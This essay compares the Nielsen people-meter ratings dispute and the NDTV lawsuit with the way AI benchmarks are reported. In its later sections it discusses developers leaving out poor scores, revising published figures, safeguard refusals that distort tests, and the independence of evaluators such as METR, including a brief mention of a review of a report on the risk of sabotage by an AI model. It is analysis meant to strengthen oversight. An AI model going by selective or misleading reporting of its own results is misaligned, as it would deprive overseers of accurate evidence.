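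The effects of the boycott and the audit are hard to separate. Together they seem to have worked well, because the stations were withholding money from a service with known faults, and Nielsen had a list of what to fix. The dispute also stayed largely inside the industry, so it gave viewers no reason to distrust the people who came to install meters.

### Don't Count Us Out

Early in 2004, Nielsen's test results from New York alarmed News Corporation, which owned the Fox stations and some affiliates of a smaller network, UPN. *The Parkers*, a UPN comedy popular with Black viewers, had lost 62% of its audience under the new meters, according to Daily Research News. In late February, two News Corporation executives asked Nielsen to delay the launch. Nielsen's chief executive, Susan Whiting, later said one of them had told her, "We will stop you. We will discredit you." News Corporation denied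 making a threat, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Political Opposites Costar in a TV Ratings Drama*.

News Corporation hired the Glover Park Group, a consultancy whose partners had worked for Bill Clinton and Al Gore. A coalition called Don't Count Us Out soon appeared, with leaders from the New York NAACP, the Hispanic Federation and the National Hispanic Media Coalition. It claimed that the meters undercounted audiences for programmes popular with Black and Latino viewers by as much as 25%, according to HispanicAd. It marched on New York's City Hall, bought advertisements and sent Black households a recorded message warning that they could lose their favourite shows. One television advertisement gave a free number that connected callers to Whiting's office. The Los Angeles Times reported that the campaign cost an estimated $2–5 million and that the coalition's messages left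 out who was paying.

Glover Park later said on its website that it had done the campaign for News Corporation and had "enlisted community activists". Next TV's *Glover Park* reports that Nielsen called this an admission, and that the coalition replied it had always discussed News Corporation's support openly. Reporters knew about the money, but a family that picked up the telephone had no way to know. "Front group" is therefore a fair description of the advertising, but it is less fair to the members, some of whom had complained about Nielsen's samples for years. Alex Nogales of the National Hispanic Media Coalition had also criticised News Corporation for buying up media companies.

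The campaign may also have damaged the ratings it criticised. A household that thinks Nielsen is cheating it has less reason to accept a meter or keep pressing the buttons. Media Rating Council's *New York Local People Meter Statement* (2004) warned that public campaigns might have harmed all of New York's television measurements, including the existing diary service, and condemned their use by a Nielsen client. In June the Media Rating Council told media companies not to sponsor or carry advertising that could change who took part in surveys. Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nielsen Advertising Is Opposed* (2004) reported that Don't Count Us Out accused the council of stifling debate.

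### What the auditors found

Nielsen attributed the fall in Fox's ratings to Black viewers moving to cable channels such as Black Entertainment Television, which endorsed the meters and whose ratings rose under them. But a faulty sample would also have lowered Fox's ratings, so the fall alone couldn't show who was right.

The MRC withheld accreditation in New York on 27 May 2004, though it considered people meters better than the existing method. After parts of the confidential audit leaked, Nielsen published an itemised reply, preserved in HispanicAd's *Nielsen & Local People Meters*. Nielsen said it had failed in four of about 85 areas. The auditors checked the race recorded for 30 homes and disagreed with Nielsen on two. If those 30 homes were a random sample, the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 22%, so the audit didn't justify either Nielsen's reassurance or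 the coalition's alarm.

The fault rates were more worrying. A home "faults" when its meter fails or its members don't use it properly. At one point 25% of Black households were faulting, compared with 16% of all households. Suppose a panel has 200 Black homes and 800 others, and 25% of the Black homes and 14% of the others fault. Black homes would then make up 150 of the 838 homes Nielsen could use, or 17.9% instead of 20%.

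Nielsen could correct the count by recruiting extra Black homes, and it said it already had more than their share. But Nielsen also noted in its reply that large homes with several sets faulted more often. If those homes watched more UPN, replacing them with smaller Black households would give Nielsen the right number of Black homes but still understate UPN's audience. So the coalition had identified a real way the meters could undercount Black viewers, although the audit didn't establish an undercount anywhere near 25%.

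David Poltrack, the chief researcher at CBS, had a more precise objection. Spanish speakers made up 21% of the people classified as Black in New York's meter sample but only 11% in the diary sample. That difference would lower the ratings of English-language shows such as *The Parkers* even if every meter worked. Poltrack thought the true share lay between the two, which meant that the old diaries had probably overstated those shows' ratings.

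Nielsen suggested that the campaign had made Black households less cooperative. It sent nine more field representatives to New York, and by mid-June the fault rate among those households averaged 18%. The campaign was still running then, so the extra fieldwork probably explains much of the improvement. Nielsen had begun selling the ratings on 3 June. The MRC refused accreditation again in August and granted it conditionally in October, once Nielsen had a credible plan for recording race and its fault rates had improved, according to the record of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

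### The task force and the settlement

In April 2004 Nielsen and Charles Rangel, a New York congressman, set up a Nielsen-funded task force on the measurement of minority audiences. It reported the following March. According to TVWeek's *Nielsen Agrees to Implement Task Force Recommendations* (2005), its main proposals were to recruit extra people of colour, record the race and language of each person instead of each household, train homes that were likely to fault, and have outsiders study the effect of faults. Nielsen agreed to many of them. The task force partly supported the critics even though it depended on Nielsen's money, which makes its findings more persuasive than if it had praised Nielsen.

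Other reviewers were less sympathetic to the critics. The Tomás Rivera Policy Institute, which studies Latino issues, found no documented proof that people meters measured Latino viewing unreliably, according to Daily Research News. It also found that the sample in a competing study by Rincón and Associates was less accurate than the press had been told.

The task force then turned to the MRC. The Independent Task Force on Television Measurement's *Select Committee Report* (2005) pointed out that media companies could collect several votes through their subsidiaries. In 2004 NBC, CBS's owner and Univision had five votes each, while all the advertising agencies together had eight. One network researcher said members had begun voting for their companies' interests instead of what they thought right as researchers. Ballots had also become secret, so nobody could check how members voted.

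Kathy Crawford, who bought local airtime for the agency MindShare, told the Senate that fault rates were a "red herring". She said the same members had regularly accredited the older combination of meters and diaries when its fault rates were even higher. If she was right, the broadcasters had tolerated high fault rates until lower ratings came with them. But her clients stood to gain from lower ratings, and a fault that members had ignored was still worth repairing.

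The fight ended when Nielsen and News Corporation signed an eight-year ratings deal. Don't Count Us Out, which had been silent for a year, issued a statement applauding it. MediaPost's *Don't Count Us Out Counts Nielsen Back In* also reports that Nielsen had promised to spend $50 million on representing minority viewers better. Those viewers may well have benefited, but no one had established whether they had been undercounted, or by how much.

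### NDTV goes to court

In 2012 New Delhi Television (NDTV), an Indian broadcaster, sued Nielsen and WPP's Kantar group in New York. Nielsen and WPP ran TAM, the joint venture that produced Indian television ratings before BARC. NDTV said TAM field staff had offered, for $250–500 per home per month, to influence what panel homes watched. It alleged eight years of manipulation and sought at least $810 million, according to Daily Research News' *New York Court Throws Out Ratings Bribery Suit* (2013).

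Nielsen replied that NDTV had bought TAM's ratings for 14 years and had reportedly doubted them since 2001 without acting, according to Daily Research News' *Nielsen Seeks Dismissal of Indian TAM Suit*. But a broadcaster needs ratings to sell its advertising time, so it may keep buying figures it distrusts, which weakens Nielsen's argument.

The court dismissed the case in March 2013, mainly because most of the witnesses and evidence were in India. The judge asked NDTV's lawyers why they didn't sue there, where they could also sue TAM, according to Firstpost's *NDTV-TAM imbroglio*. NDTV appealed, arguing that it could not bring its claims against Nielsen in India (Research Live's *NDTV appeals dismissal of Indian TV ratings claims*). In November an appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal, according to Nielsen's law firm (Paul, Weiss, *Nielsen Wins Affirmance of Dismissal of Case Brought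 by New Delhi Television*, 2013). The New York courts never decided whether anyone had bribed the panel homes.

### Leaving out the bad score

AI developers rarely need campaigns or lawsuits to counter a benchmark they dislike, because they choose which results go into a launch announcement. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that they can publish scores from the benchmarks on which a model does well and omit the rest.

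Outsiders can seldom prove that a developer has hidden a test result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but found them for only 49,865 of the about 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, or 1.4%. Many of the missing pairs would make no sense, such as a coding test for a model that can't code. Still, missing results are so common that outsiders can't tell whether a developer hid a result or never ran the test. For 98.2% of the pairs that have a result, only one party reported it.

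There is therefore little public evidence of developers dropping a benchmark after a poor result, and finding more would usually require a leak. Meta's 27 private variants of Llama 4 come close to an example, as does a chart xAI published in February 2025. It showed xAI's Grok 3 models beating OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics exam. Grok's best scores came from taking the most common of 64 answers, and xAI left out OpenAI's score under the same procedure. On first answers alone, o3-mini-high did better. One of xAI's founders replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too.

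OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified is easier to defend, because OpenAI published evidence against the test that its rivals could dispute.

A developer can also revise a score after people have seen it. In September 2026 OpenAI's launch page for its Astra model gave a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies and found that this figure and four others had changed by 5:20 that afternoon, about two hours after OpenAI announced the final version of the page. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of the model's performance. That may be true, but a dated note on the page would have let readers judge the changes.

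The scores that developers do publish seem fairly reliable. Epoch AI compared developers' own results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. A comparison like this can miss a small exaggeration, but leaving out results still looks like a bigger problem than making them up, at least on well-known benchmarks that others can repeat.

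For safety tests, one remedy is for developers to publicly register in advance the kinds of results that would indicate a substantial rise in risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends this after finding that developers varied considerably in how they reported tests of chemical and biological risk. If a developer left a registered test out of its final report, readers would notice.

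### Restrictions on outside tests

Software companies have long restricted tests by contract. In the 1980s Oracle disliked a comparison of databases led by David DeWitt, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and began forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Other software firms copied the term, now known as a DeWitt clause. There is little public evidence of a leading AI developer using such a clause in 2025 or 2026 to suppress a finding. The documented restrictions are mostly rights to redact, like those Anthropic had over METR's report.

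Safeguards can interfere with a test even when no clause restricts testing. When Claude Fable 5 flagged a prompt as risky, evaluators using Anthropic's API got a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on about 8% of the tasks in its main index.

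Suppose a model would solve 70% of tasks without a safeguard, and 8% of typical tasks trigger it. Counting refusals as failures lowers the score to 64.4%. If an older model takes over the tasks that trigger the safeguard and solves 60% of them, the score is 69.2%. A developer could fairly complain about the first figure and a rival about the second, so the evaluator should publish both. Anthropic's safeguards made independent scores harder to compare, though they probably had nothing to do with avoiding scrutiny.

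Public disputes between developers and the evaluators they invite are also rare, perhaps because the two usually settle disagreements over a draft, where outsiders can't see who conceded.

### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 SE Gyges, a newsletter writer from outside the AI industry, argued that the AI evaluator METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic. Gyges first cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit, and Gyges thinks METR would fail the same standard.

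Gyges also objected that METR had only about 35 staff and that free use of AI models is worth money even if METR never sells it. The argument about donations is more speculative. METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR, but admits this can't be proved.

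The objection about social ties is the strongest because METR concedes the facts. The objection about staff numbers is fair against any claim that METR supervises the whole company, but six people can study one narrow question. METR had said earlier that its work on GPT-4 and Claude was a set of informal pilots and that it had not audited either model. Amodei made the comparison with bank supervisors.

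Two days later, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. People in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small world, which explains such ties but does not reduce their effect.

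Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined AEF-1, the standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. Its checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer at the same time, but none about recent jobs or pending offers. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment published in November. METR disclosed this, but it could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question. The journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

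This is the most useful of the three criticisms because it is easy to act on. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add job talks and close relatives to the list. Bak-Coleman also found that the standard requires evaluators to disclose investments by a developer's competitors but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Goodfire, for example, now assesses OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls it.

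### Judging a self-interested critic

An objection to a measurement should count for more when the objector benefits from the measurement. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new ratings method is flawed. A broadcast network that loses from the method would object 90% of the time if the method is flawed and 80% of the time if it is sound, so its objection raises the chance of a flaw only to about 33%. A network that gains from the method would object 20% of the time if the method is flawed and 2% of the time if it is sound, so its objection would raise the chance from 30% to about 81%.

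It also helps to ask whether the objection predicts something others can check, whether the critic would accept an independent re-run of the measurement, and who would benefit from a rival one.

| Question | News Corporation and the people meters | Gyges and METR |
|---|---|---|
| Did the critic object when the numbers were favourable? | The campaign began after its test ratings fell, though some of its allies had complained for years | The critic isn't a measured party, and wrote before METR's November assessment |
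| Does the objection predict something checkable? | Yes: auditors could check fault rates and records of race | Partly: a team without ties could look for softened findings |
| Would the critic accept an independent re-run? | Doubtful: the coalition threatened legal action after Nielsen offered to run diaries and meters together for three months | Probably: the critic wants an accounting firm to publicly review METR's conflicts |
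| Who funds or gains from a rival? | Nielsen alleged that News Corporation wanted a system the industry could control, but offered no proof | The critic promotes no rival evaluator and prefers government regulation |

News Corporation does badly on the first question and not much better on the third, yet the auditors confirmed part of its complaint. Once an auditor has measured the fault rate, it no longer matters who complained, so the questions are most useful for deciding how far to trust an objection that nobody has checked.

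Gyges makes a better argument about motive, but the central claim is harder to check because friendship would mostly affect what an evaluator leaves out. The evidence so far is mixed. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, but it admits that the prospect of future invitations influenced parts of its Hugging Face report. Gyges would have a much stronger case if a team with no social ties to Anthropic judged the same confidential evidence and reached consistently harsher conclusions than METR.

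Other critics of today's evaluators may also be their rivals. The head of AI at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and miss things such as how often a model writes insecure code. He may be right, but his company could win business if others agree.

### Protecting the measurer

A measurer is easier to discredit when somebody else finds its mistakes first. Nielsen explained its New York audit in detail only after the leak, when the coalition was already advertising against it. An evaluator should keep a public list of corrections with the old figure, the new one, the date and the reason. Critics should do the same. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's estimates had very wide margins of error and relied on too few long tasks, and that METR had not tested two popular coding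 tools. A reader pointed out that METR had tested both and found no difference. The critics marked their mistake at the top of the post, so readers could concentrate on the other two points.

Evaluators can also publicly judge the secrecy that companies impose on them. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed how much the company had redacted, why, how the redactions balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether the missing material mattered. This gives critics more specific claims to dispute than whether METR is too friendly to Anthropic.

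Measured parties need somewhere to appeal besides the press. The MRC lets a ratings company put its reply in the audit report, word for word, and has a formal hearing procedure for suspending or withdrawing accreditation. A developer that disputes an AI score should have a similar right, but it should have to name the error and estimate how much correcting it would change the score. A second team could then re-run that part of the test within, say, three weeks and publish its result beside the objection. The original score should stay public during the appeal, with a note attached, so that a developer can't hide a bad result during launch week by appealing.

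The developer could pay for the re-run and get a refund if the error proves real, with the fee waived for small companies. The people who decide appeals should vote openly, as the task force wanted the MRC's members to do.

An appeals process is of little use if the losing party can then bankrupt the evaluator. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Until such funding exists, an evaluator can reduce its risk by having many funders on staggered contracts. If ten funders each provide a tenth of its income under five-year contracts, and two contracts expire each year, a funder that dislikes a result can remove only 10% of the budget, and only when its own contract ends. Even if all ten acted together, they could remove only 20% in the first year,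 which would give the evaluator time to correct a real fault, as Nielsen did in Boston.
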